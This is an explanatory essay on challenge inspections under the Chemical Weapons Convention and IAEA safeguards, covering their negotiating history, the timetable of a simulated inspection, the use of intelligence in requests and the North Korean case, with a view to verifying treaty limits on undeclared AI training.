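# Challenge inspections in arms control treaties and their possible use against undeclared AI training

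## What a challenge inspection is

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and many let inspectors visit the places where states make or keep controlled items. Most of these visits are routine. A state that has joined the treaty (a treaty party) reports its relevant factories, stores and laboratories, and inspectors visit these declared sites to check the report. A government that intends to cheat therefore has good reason to do so at a site it has never reported, where routine inspectors do not go.

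A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a named site, declared or not, prompted by a suspected violation there. The suspicion may come from a treaty party or from the inspectorate, the international body that employs the inspectors. Two such bodies are the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law at Kyoto University, explains why the right to challenge inspections is needed. He argues that most verification systems start from what states declare, and so do little about undeclared facilities, where a proliferating country may put its illegal work.

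Researchers now propose the same right for artificial intelligence, because a party to a treaty limiting training runs (the computations that produce AI models) could cheat in the same way, by using an unreported data centre. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, includes a challenge right in its outline of an AI treaty organisation.

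### The parts of the definition

The fullest legal model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A challenge inspection under this article has five elements:

- A named site. The state that asks for the inspection (the requesting state) identifies a facility or location on the territory of another party (the inspected state), or in any other place under that party's jurisdiction or control.
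- A stated suspicion. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern, and the inspectors may only establish facts that bear on the possible violation.
- Short notice. The Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, passes the request to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry, although the team may wait several days more before it enters the site itself.
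- No right of refusal. The inspected state must admit the team. It may shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it may not decline the visit.
- An independent team. The Director-General chooses the inspectors. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the final report records any refusal of an observer.

The Executive Council, an elected group of treaty parties (41 in the OPCW), reviews inspection requests and results. It can stop an inspection before it starts, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

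A government with no legal right to refuse a challenge inspection can still physically turn inspectors away. Doing so breaches the treaty whatever the site contains, so the other parties have a breach to respond to even if they never learn what was inside.

The words "jurisdiction or control" also create a difficulty, which Asada discusses in Thakur and Haru. A treaty party may keep military bases in a country that has not joined the convention. If nobody could inspect those bases, the party could hide chemical weapons there, but the host country has never agreed to admit inspectors. The drafters compromised by requiring the treaty party to take all necessary measures to secure access and, if it fails, to demonstrate that it took them. Because the party only has to try, the two governments could exploit the rule by acting together.

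### Neighbouring procedures

Routine inspections differ from challenge inspections mainly in that they involve no accusation, so an inspector's visit to a declared plant does not imply wrongdoing by its owner. They are also far more common. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, records in Thakur and Haru that the OPCW's members approved 132 industry inspections for 2003 alone.

Some inspections require no accusation but still leave the choice of site open. The Canadian Government's *Systems Study of an International Verification Organization on Chemical Weapons* (1987), written while the Chemical Weapons Convention was still being negotiated, listed visits on a continuous, periodic, quota or random basis, and put "challenge" procedures in a separate category of non-routine verification. Under a quota, a state has a fixed number of visits to make or to accept, and the visiting side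 need not explain its choice, which avoids a diplomatic dispute. But the visits can run out, and a state that has received its full quota knows it is safe from further quota visits for a while. The Convention does not limit how many challenge inspections a state can request or receive.

A state that doubts another's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention can also request clarification, directly or through the Executive Council, and the other state has 10 days to answer. Parties should try this first "whenever possible", but they keep the right to go straight to a challenge inspection. Unlike an inspection, a request for clarification brings only a written explanation from the suspected government, with no visit to the site.

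The IAEA's special inspection comes closest to a challenge inspection. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, describe it as the agency's most powerful inspection provision, which allows it to make a legally binding request to inspect undeclared sites when it has a reason. Because the agency makes the request, no state has to make an accusation. When the agency suspects a violation at a particular place, a special inspection is in substance a challenge inspection. But the agency can also request one because it lacks the information it needs to do its job, and then it may not suspect any particular site.

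The IAEA has a milder power, called complementary access, in states that accept an additional protocol to their inspection agreements. Inspectors use it to look at places beyond the ordinary inspection points to check whether a state's declarations are complete. They may act on an inconsistency and do not need to allege a violation.

An investigation of alleged use begins when somebody reports a chemical attack, and inspectors try to establish whether it happened. It differs from a challenge inspection in procedure. A request under Article IX can start either kind of inquiry, but a separate part of the convention's annex on verification governs cases of alleged use. A 1987 Canadian Government study made a similar distinction. It grouped allegations of use under challenge inspection but took the staffing for them from a separate handbook. Evidence of an attack is found with the victims and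 at the site of the attack, which may be far from the factory that made the weapon.

Inspections imposed on a defeated state rest on coercion. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. According to the IAEA, the resolution required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons-usable material and related facilities, called for immediate on-site inspection, and gave the agency 45 days to plan how to destroy, remove or render harmless what it found. Iraq had not negotiated these terms and gained no right to inspect other states in return. Coercion still did not secure Iraq's cooperation. CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare policy, describes a team of UN biological-weapons inspectors who arrived in Baghdad on 1 July 1996 for a planned eight days. Iraqi officials insisted on choosing whom the team could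 interview, and the team left on 3 July.

### Two borderline cases

In 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA to inspect the country. Acton and colleagues explain that it wanted to build confidence that it had abandoned the Ceausescu regime's nuclear weapons programme. On 17 June the agency's Director General reported the result to its Board of Governors, in an account reproduced in a United Nations document. The special inspection confirmed that experiments in December 1985 had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. This was a minute fraction of what a bomb requires, but Romania had still violated its obligation to report it to the agency.

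The visit had a legal basis, an independent team and a real finding, but it was not a challenge inspection, because the inspected state had disclosed the violation itself and wanted the inspectors to come. It therefore did not test short notice or the duty to admit the team. In 2009 Acton and colleagues could find only two cases in which anyone had invoked the IAEA's special inspection, one in Romania and one in North Korea, which refused in 1993. By that count, the agency had never carried out a special inspection of a state that did not want one.

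A short-notice visit to a declared site is a challenge inspection if it responds to an alleged violation there, and a routine one if the site was selected at random. Challenge inspections exist because of hidden sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at "any facility or location". They are also useful at declared sites, because a state can report a plant accurately, receive routine inspectors there, and misuse it between visits. Mathews notes in Thakur and Haru that in the 1980s Iraq's chemical weapons programme used several plants of types that the convention now places under ordinary industrial declarations.

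### From "any time, any place" to managed access

George Bush, then vice-president of the United States, took the idea to Geneva on 18 April 1984, when he presented an American draft of a chemical weapons ban to the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral forum negotiating one. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984) sets out his reasoning. States would need to know that the others had destroyed their declared stocks and production facilities, and that they had no undeclared ones. Continuous on-site monitoring could verify the destruction, but Bush told the delegates that hidden stocks and plants "remain our most formidable challenge". He proposed an "open invitation", under which each party would open all its military, government-owned or government-controlled facilities to international inspection on short notice.

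The proposal became known as a plan for inspections at any time and any place with no right of refusal, which is how Smithson describes it in *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the convention's first two years. The pledge in Bush's speech was narrower, since it covered government sites and did not mention private ones. Smithson writes that the proposal shocked other governments because the monitoring of arms control agreements had until then relied solely on national technical means, which are a state's own tools for watching other states, such as satellites and sensors. Her statement fits agreements between the two superpowers better than it fits nuclear safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union did not exchange even routine inspections until mid-1988, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

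The Soviet Union rejected the American draft at once, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, but negotiators used it as the basis of their working text. The Soviet position changed three years later, on 6 August 1987, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the conference that his delegation would now work for a legally binding requirement to accept challenge inspections, with no right of refusal. His speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Compte rendu définitif de la quatre cent vingt-huitième séance* (1987). He also invited the negotiators to see Soviet chemical munitions at the Shikhany military site, and they went there that October.

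The United States then moved away from its own proposal. By May 1991, observers of the talks saw signs of a shift towards a British idea called managed access, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*. Under managed access, the inspected state may, for example, cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors into only a random selection of a building's rooms.

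The United States then submitted a weaker paper jointly with Britain, Australia and Japan on 15 July 1991. According to CBW Events, the challenged state would negotiate the boundary of the site with the inspectors but have the final word on it, and the time between challenge and inspection would be substantially longer. Unnamed American defence officials reportedly explained the change by saying they feared that inspectors' air samples might reveal the chemistry of the radar-evading material on Stealth aircraft. Martin Lancaster, a member of Congress who observed the negotiations, judged that the change would cut the treaty's verifiability to "no better than 10 or 15 percent". France also objected and proposed amendments to strengthen the text, which reportedly had wide support, including from the Soviet Union.

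British officials had argued for a more probing form of managed access, and their ministers were in an uncomfortable position. On 25 July 1991, a member of parliament asked whether the government still supported challenge inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal" (Hansard, 1991). The minister, Douglas Hogg, did not repeat that phrase but replied that intrusive challenge inspections remained an essential element of the future treaty.

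The chairman of the negotiations, Adolf Ritter von Wagner of Germany, released a draft final text on 22 June 1992, and the United States accepted it on 23 July. The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It combines the two positions. The inspected state cannot veto a visit, a condition the Soviet Union had accepted in 1987, but it can negotiate how much the inspectors see inside.

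### Who inspects whom

A treaty must also specify who employs the inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, each party used its own. For thirteen years, some thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors are international civil servants.

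Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to measure how often treaties assign inspections to the parties themselves, to an organisation that the treaty creates, or to an existing organisation. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. New or existing organisations account for 4.9% of the bilateral mechanisms and 47.4% of the multilateral ones. Their explanation is that two states can manage mutual visits but hundreds of pairs cannot easily coordinate them, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

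Clauses on national technical means follow a similar pattern. The database contains 10 clauses that forbid a state to interfere with another's satellites and sensors, and 7 that forbid concealment from them. All 17 are in bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties.

These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and need some care. They count treaty provisions, not actual visits, so a clause that has never been used counts the same as one in daily use. The multilateral figure is below half, so institutional inspection is common in large treaties but far from universal. Separate findings on challenge inspections had not yet been published. The categories record who carries out an inspection but not who can request it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an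 international team carries out a challenge inspection, but only a state can request one.

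## The course of an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a time limit for almost every step of a challenge inspection. The limits are in Part X of its verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most run from the moment the inspectors reach the point of entry, the airport or port where they enter the country. "Hour 36", for example, means 36 hours after that arrival.

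No state had requested a challenge inspection by May 2002, five years after the Convention took effect. That month the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought 28 experts from eight countries to Washington to work through an imaginary one. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) contains the scenario and a summary of the discussion. Several governments had already run trial inspections at home with teams of about ten, and the organisers wanted to know what would happen with a larger team at a large site. The participants included government officials, an OPCW inspector and a former UN weapons inspector, but none of them had seen a challenge inspection under the Convention, so their conclusions are informed opinion.

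### The suspicion and the request

The suspected country in the scenario is the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, or D.I.R.E., a treaty party that has long been on bad terms with the United States. The suspect site is the Chamberlain Facility, a state-owned complex of about 50 structures on some 700 acres. It makes agricultural chemicals and light machinery. D.I.R.E. has declared none of its plants.

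The United States has three pieces of intelligence. An American children's doctor, back from aid work in D.I.R.E., reports that a chemical worker told her a plant at Chamberlain was making "gas warfare agents". She can describe him but does not know his name. In an intercepted phone call, two plant managers argue about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order, and one of the chemicals is an ingredient of nerve agents. Overhead infrared images show night-time work that is unusual for the complex.

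The United States could first request clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a 10-day limit for a reply. If the request goes through the Executive Council, the council has one day to pass it on and another to return the answer, which extends the limit to 12 days. The workshop participants thought that many governments would take an inspection request without private talks first as a "slap in the face". But asking for clarification also warns a violator, who can then remove evidence. The participants recommended talks for minor concerns and an immediate inspection request for serious ones, such as suspected production. In the scenario, the United States requests an inspection without first asking for clarification.

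Besides the suspicion and its basis, a request must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the requesting state's observer and the treaty provisions concerned, and give the size and type of the site. It need not give the site's location. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, explains that the requesting state can withhold the location until the Director-General needs it for the formal notice, to reduce the chance that the inspected state learns it early.

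This protection is limited. A suspected state that sits on the council sees the request at once, and the workshop participants expected a suspected state outside the council to hear of it from a council member or from the inspectors' preparations. A government that is breaking the treaty also knows where the violation is, so it can start removing evidence before anyone names the site.

In the scenario, the American request reaches The Hague at 7:45 a.m. on Monday 1 July 2002. The Executive Council meets that afternoon and does not have the votes to stop the inspection.

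### Getting the team to the country

The inspectorate decides it needs 30 inspectors, but flights are scarce. The OPCW has no aircraft, and its planners had found both buying and chartering them too expensive. A charter crew would also need visas and permission to fly over the countries on the way. Two airlines fly daily from Amsterdam to D.I.R.E., but each can take only ten passengers per flight for the next five days. The team also has six tonnes of equipment to transport. The mission has no separate fund, so paying for it means cutting routine inspections later in the year.

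The Director-General therefore sends an advance team of four, together with the American observer, and books the other 26 inspectors on three flights the next day. He notifies D.I.R.E. at 4:00 a.m. on 2 July, 12 hours and 20 minutes before the advance team is due. The team's flight lands 40 minutes late, at 5:00 p.m., which becomes hour 0.

Sending a few people ahead starts the clock sooner but does not necessarily get inspectors to the site sooner. D.I.R.E. officials keep the four advance inspectors at the airport until the rest of the team has landed and the officials have examined the equipment. The participants thought D.I.R.E. was within its rights, because the inspected state only has to deliver the team to the site's perimeter by hour 36. Checking every item of equipment could itself take four to six hours. The participants advised that an advance team should have one inspector for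 each entrance to the site, plus one. Chamberlain has four gates, so the advance team was one person short.

### Drawing the perimeter

The two sides must then agree on the boundary of the area to inspect. The requesting state proposes a line, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that without this rule, a requesting state could force its way into a building by drawing the line along the outside walls.

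The inspected state may accept the requested perimeter or, by hour 24, propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the whole requested area and "should" stay close to it. According to the American commentary, "should" leaves the inspected state free to draw the perimeter as far out as it likes. If the two sides disagree, the inspected state must take the team to the alternative perimeter by hour 36, and they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours. If they still don't agree, the alternative perimeter becomes final.

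The workshop participants saw two reasons for an inspected state to ask for a larger area. It would keep the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, and it would give the state more places to hide things and the inspectors more ground to search. A team that objects to the larger area loses time arguing about it.

D.I.R.E. proposes its larger perimeter at hour 16. The inspectorate accepts it within about an hour, with one change along the river. D.I.R.E. doesn't agree to the change until hour 28, four hours after perimeter talks at the point of entry should have ended. Buses then take the team 150 miles to the site, arriving at 2:00 a.m. on 4 July, hour 33.

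### How long the inspected state can wait

By then the perimeter is settled, but D.I.R.E. tells the team leader that the inspection will begin at hour 108. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires access "as soon as possible" and no later than hour 108. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considers the full 108 hours an absolute right, but others dispute this. An honest government may need some of the time to find out who owns the site, obtain a map and protect unrelated secrets. In the United States, it may also need a criminal warrant for each owner who refuses entry.

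| Step | Latest time under the Convention | D.I.R.E. scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the site's location | 12 hours before arrival | 13 hours before arrival |
| Arrival at the point of entry | Hour 0 | 5:00 p.m., 2 July |
| Inspected state starts recording exits | Hour 12 | Start time not given |
| Inspected state proposes another perimeter | Hour 24 | Hour 16 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | Hour 36 | Hour 33 |
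| End of perimeter talks | Hour 108 (36 + 72) | Hour 28 |
| Access to the site | Hour 108 | Hour 108 |
| End of the inspection | Hour 192 (108 + 84) | Hour 192 |

The inspected state can therefore have 120 hours (12 + 108), or five days, between notice and access. D.I.R.E. has 121 because the flight was late. The total can be higher still, because the Director-General may give more than the minimum 12 hours' notice.

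Most declared sites get much less warning. The inspected state has 24 hours after the team arrives to bring it to the perimeter, and at most three more for a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan. Inspectors therefore get access within 27 hours of arriving, or within 39 hours of the notice if it was given 12 hours before they arrived. According to the commentary, the drafters wanted a challenge inspection of these sites to come with no more warning than a routine one, for which the notice ranges from 39 to 123 hours. The faster timetable applies only to the declared plant, not the buildings around it. It also excludes a broad class of ordinary chemical plants, which follow the slower rules even though states declare them.

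Undeclared sites, the main targets of challenge inspections, therefore get the longest warning. The drafters allowed more time because these sites may be remote and are more likely to hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

### Watching the exits

To limit what a violator can do with this time, the Convention requires the inspected state to begin recording, by hour 12, every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. The state can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, or use chemical detection equipment that the team supplies. It can also let some of the inspectors do the recording. Its own staff only have to watch, and need not stop or search anyone. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

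The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the perimeter. They work in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it, logging and filming the traffic at each exit. They may also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. Within the band, they have a right to take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent.

Inspectors may also examine departing traffic, but only under managed access. If the inspected state limits what they see inside a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. American negotiators insisted on the words "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that inspectors would have no right to search every vehicle.

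Inspectors may not search people entering or leaving the site, vehicles entering it, or personal passenger vehicles leaving it. The American commentary counts individually owned cars, small trucks and recreational vehicles as personal passenger vehicles, but not government, military or commercial vehicles. One reason for the exemption is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches.

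The gap is large at a busy plant. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical site, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift. The inspectors could not check them all and concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Chamberlain has about 600 workers on two shifts, and the workshop participants saw nothing to stop a facility from sending out incriminating documents in private cars.

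### Whether five days is enough for a clean-up

Critics of the timetable can object that five days is long enough to remove the evidence. The exit rules do not cover all of this time equally. If each step takes as long as the Convention permits, the 120 hours divide as follows:

- For the first 24 hours, from the notice to hour 12, nobody has to record what leaves.
- For the next 24 hours, only the inspected state keeps a record.
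- For the last 72 hours, the inspectors watch the exits themselves.

In the scenario, the first period lasts 25 hours, so a violator that acts as soon as it receives the notice can send out loaded trucks before any duty to record them begins. The requesting state may be watching from above, but the inspectors cannot count on that.

The usual reply is that a clean-up leaves evidence. Production contaminates equipment, soil and drains, and scrubbing may not remove every trace. Under the Convention, inspectors may test samples for the chemicals on its lists or for their degradation products (the substances they break down into), even if the inspected state insists on limiting the analysis. Trucks that leave after hour 12 should appear in the logs, and the inspected state would have to explain an unusual number of them.

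This reply is most convincing when the violator is hiding a production plant, because the equipment is hard to move and the ground may be contaminated. It is weaker for sealed munitions, which can be trucked away within the first day and may leave little residue, and weakest for documents. The workshop proceedings give no estimate of how long traces survive a determined clean-up, so they do not settle the matter even for production plants.

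Inspectors also have to sample in the right place. They have a right to take samples at the perimeter, but the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site notes that they must negotiate all sampling inside it. In the scenario, D.I.R.E. refuses to let them sample what appear to be drums of chemical waste and offers effluent from the waste-treatment plant instead. The samples contain no chemicals from Schedule 1, the Convention's strictest list, and none of their degradation products. But the treatment plant also takes waste from other chemical plants in the area, so a clean result reveals little about the drums or the building they came from.

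### Eighty-four hours inside

The inspection itself may last up to 84 consecutive hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it. At Chamberlain, it runs from 5:00 a.m. on Sunday 7 July to 5:00 p.m. on Wednesday 10 July. The workshop participants expected inspectors to divide each day into eight hours of inspection, eight of reporting and support work, and eight of rest.

Chemical analysis takes up much of this time. Setting up and testing the laboratory equipment takes four to six hours. The inspectorate estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most seven samples: two environmental, two or three liquid, and one or two of waste water. To be sure of results before departure, the team should take its samples within the first 36 hours, at least 48 hours before the inspection ends. The request to sample the drums at Chamberlain came on the last day, so even if D.I.R.E. had agreed,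 the team might have needed extra time or an outside laboratory.

The scenario also shows how an inspected state can appear cooperative while making the work harder. On the second day, the inspectors find that D.I.R.E. has told all the workers to stay at home. Officials explain that this gives the team freer access and leaves it only one gate to guard. But only the manager is left to interview, and the inspectors wait outside several buildings while somebody looks for the keys. The next day, D.I.R.E. admits them to only five of the 15 rooms in the research laboratory.

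Inspectors may learn more from records than from people. The participants wanted team members who could audit production logs, overtime sheets and purchase orders. At Chamberlain, inspectors could use such records to check the report of night-time work and the intercepted argument about missing chemicals, unless someone had already taken the records off the site.

The OPCW's inspectorate had few interpreters who understood technical language, and it could not add outside linguists to a team without a lengthy approval process. During a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. The OPCW also did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, so a team could examine a hard disk only as far as its members' skills allowed.

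### The report and the council's review

The team must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its headquarters, and he sends it to the requesting state, the inspected state and the Executive Council. Within 20 days of the inspection, the inspected state receives a draft of the final report and may ask the inspectorate not to circulate confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. It describes what the inspectors found, how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this enabled them to do their job.

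The inspectors supply the facts, and the Executive Council makes the political and legal judgement on whether the state has broken the treaty, as Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Some negotiators had wanted each state to judge compliance for itself. Trapp, who advised on the negotiations and later worked at the OPCW, infers from the voting rules that the council has the power to decide.

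The council must consider whether a violation occurred, whether the request fell within the Convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. Substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the council finds that a state must correct something, it can set a deadline and, if the state misses it, recommend sanctions to the conference of all treaty parties. The council can take especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council.

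At Chamberlain, the inspectors get some access to every structure but leave with some ambiguities unresolved. They find no trace of a weapons chemical. D.I.R.E.'s deputy foreign minister tells the council that the request was therefore frivolous and abusive, and demands compensation from the United States.

The workshop participants did not regard such a result as a failure of the inspection or as proof of D.I.R.E.'s innocence. They thought that a violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that held filled chemical munitions, because refusing to cooperate would do it less political damage than a proven violation. They expected inspectors to find at most a "whiff of cordite". In such a case, the council's best evidence may be the report's record of where inspectors were denied access.

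## Intelligence as grounds for a request

In the Chamberlain scenario, the United States bases its request on a doctor's report, an intercepted phone call and infrared images, none of which come from inspectors. A real request about an undeclared site would probably also rely on outside evidence, because someone other than the inspectors has to notice the site first. Treaties differ on which kinds of evidence a state may use and on who decides whether it is enough.

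### How much evidence a request needs

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the requesting state to provide "all appropriate information on the basis of which a concern has arisen" and to refrain from unfounded requests. It does not define "appropriate", set a level of probability that the suspicion must reach, or rule out any type of source, so a request can rely on the doctor, the phone call and the images. Nobody has to find the evidence convincing before the inspectors set out. The Director-General checks that the request contains the required items, and the Executive Council can stop it only on narrow grounds.

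The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, is stricter. An inspection request must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. The network records seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactivity. A state that relies on its national technical means must have gathered the information in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty.

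The treaty does not mention human sources, but this list implicitly excludes them. Under such a rule, the infrared images could support a request about Chamberlain, but the doctor's report could not. The phone call is harder to classify. Interception is a technical method, but D.I.R.E. would certainly ask whether the United States had respected its sovereignty when it listened in.

The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. Once a state has requested an inspection, the Director-General must give the council any further information that any party provides about the event, and the clause does not limit this to technical data. A government could perhaps use an informant's account at that stage to strengthen a request already based on seismic readings. The inspection needs the council's approval, so its members have to weigh the evidence, and they have 96 hours to decide.

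Drafters could adopt a strict rule because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, which distant stations can detect. All parties have access to the stations' data, so a state can cite them without revealing secrets. A chemical weapons plant gives off no comparable signal, so the same rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention would have blocked many well-founded requests. A treaty on AI training could use this rule only if hidden data centres gave off signs that outsiders could measure.

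The IAEA has a different test for special inspections. North Korea's inspection agreement, quoted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allows one if the agency considers that the information from the state "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The agency's staff make this judgement and then consult the state. If the state objects, the Board of Governors, which represents the member states, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call for it without delay.

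### Why states hold evidence back

Revealing what it knows can help a requesting state, because other governments are more likely to support a request if they can examine the evidence, and inspectors work faster if they know which building to enter. But the evidence can also reveal how the state collected it. A satellite image shows how sharp the camera is, a quotation from a phone call shows which line the state has tapped, and an informant's report can identify the informant. If D.I.R.E. learned that the tip about Chamberlain came from an American children's doctor, it could look for chemical workers who had met her.

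A suspect can also learn from detailed evidence what to hide. A violator that knows which building has attracted attention can use the whole notice period to hide what is there. In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran for access to a site that the agency calls Marivan, where it suspected past tests with explosives for nuclear weapons. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that Iran hastily razed part of the site after the request. Iran says that scavengers pulled down an abandoned building for its iron.

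Governments can avoid both risks by withholding intelligence, sometimes until it is of little use to inspectors. The United States showed the IAEA its evidence on a suspected Syrian reactor only after Israel had bombed the building. Governments can reveal part of their evidence in several ways, but each has a drawback.

A government can write a sanitised summary that gives its conclusion but not how it reached it. This protects the source, but other states have to take the conclusion on trust, and the suspected state can complain that it has nothing to answer. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) records that the agency gave Iran "detailed information" behind its questions about four undeclared locations. Iran denies this in a letter of June 2025, which the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*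 (2025). Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna had earlier complained that the satellite images attached to an agency letter of 21 May 2020 did not justify the requests, so Iran did receive something. Outsiders cannot judge how much detail came with the images.

A private briefing lets a small group see the evidence, but other governments still have to rely on what that group tells them. Secrets can also leak. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections. A suspect with such a list can prepare its answers, and perhaps its buildings, before inspectors arrive.

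Commercial satellite images avoid the problem of secrecy because anyone can buy them, including private researchers. A government can find a site with its own satellites and then make its case with a company's picture. Albright and colleagues recount that their institute published images of a clean-up at Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of Iran's nuclear weapons work, and that the IAEA used the study to request access. Inspectors visited in June 2004, but by then the clean-up had been so thorough that they could not take useful samples. Such images show roofs, trucks and disturbed earth, so the observer has to infer what is happening indoors, and publishing them also alerts the suspect.

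The inspectorate can also check a tip against its own samples, the state's declarations and open sources before it acts. A request then rests on the inspectorate's judgement instead of the informant's word. The IAEA (2020) describes an "extensive and rigorous corroboration process" for all the information it holds on Iran. But evidence can disappear during such checks, and outsiders cannot see how well the inspectorate has done them.

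### North Korea, 1992–93

The North Korean case began with the agency's own measurements. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July the results did not fit the declaration. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, told the UN Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993) that the plutonium and the waste were "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be more plutonium, though the analysis could not show whether it was grams or kilograms.

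North Korean officials had agreed to the sampling without knowing how much it would reveal, according to former IAEA staff in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The agency's laboratory methods had improved quickly because of its work in Iraq, and it had not had time to tell its members about the new techniques.

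A third party, which Blix did not name, then told the agency about possible nuclear waste sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Waste was a good thing to look for because of its volume. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

Agency officials visited two sites that September. One turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building with some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures from the time of its construction later showed them a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. More pictures, from that autumn, showed a different site at Nyongbyon with the layout of a waste store, which inspectors recognised because they knew a similar one outside Baghdad. Somebody was covering the Nyongbyon site with earth, and had removed the road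 to it and planted trees and shrubs.

The agency wanted samples from the building with the hidden floor and from the covered site. It first asked for an informal visit, which Blix thought North Korea would find easier to accept than a special inspection. North Korea objected that both places were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that it had found the inconsistencies through its own analysis and could not ignore what it knew about two likely waste sites. It formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993.

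After another refusal, Blix took the matter to the Board of Governors, which met from 22 to 25 February. In a closed session, agency experts showed the Board the satellite pictures. A former inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that they took the members through the images in order, from the visible waste area to the earth and trees covering it, and that this was enough to persuade the members. The Board called for access without taking a vote.

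North Korea did not give it. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which on 11 May called on North Korea to comply. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) covers the dispute into September. By then North Korea had suspended its withdrawal but still refused the special inspection, and it wanted an apology for a controversy that, it said, the agency had started with "false information from the third country".

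The private briefing therefore won political support but not access to the sites. The Board based its finding of a violation on North Korea's refusal to grant access, so it did not need to know what was underground. The tip remained unconfirmed.

The February meeting also changed what evidence the IAEA could use. One participant in the PNNL conversations recalls it as the first time agency staff presented third-party information to the Board. Until then, the Board had held that staff should not use information that some states could not provide. He considers this change more important than the Board's support for the inspection, which the agency already had authority to request.

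That is one person's recollection, but the IAEA had a strong reason to abandon the old rule. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that its inspection system, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors now receive voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and combine them with their own, more limited information.

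### UNSCOM in Iraq

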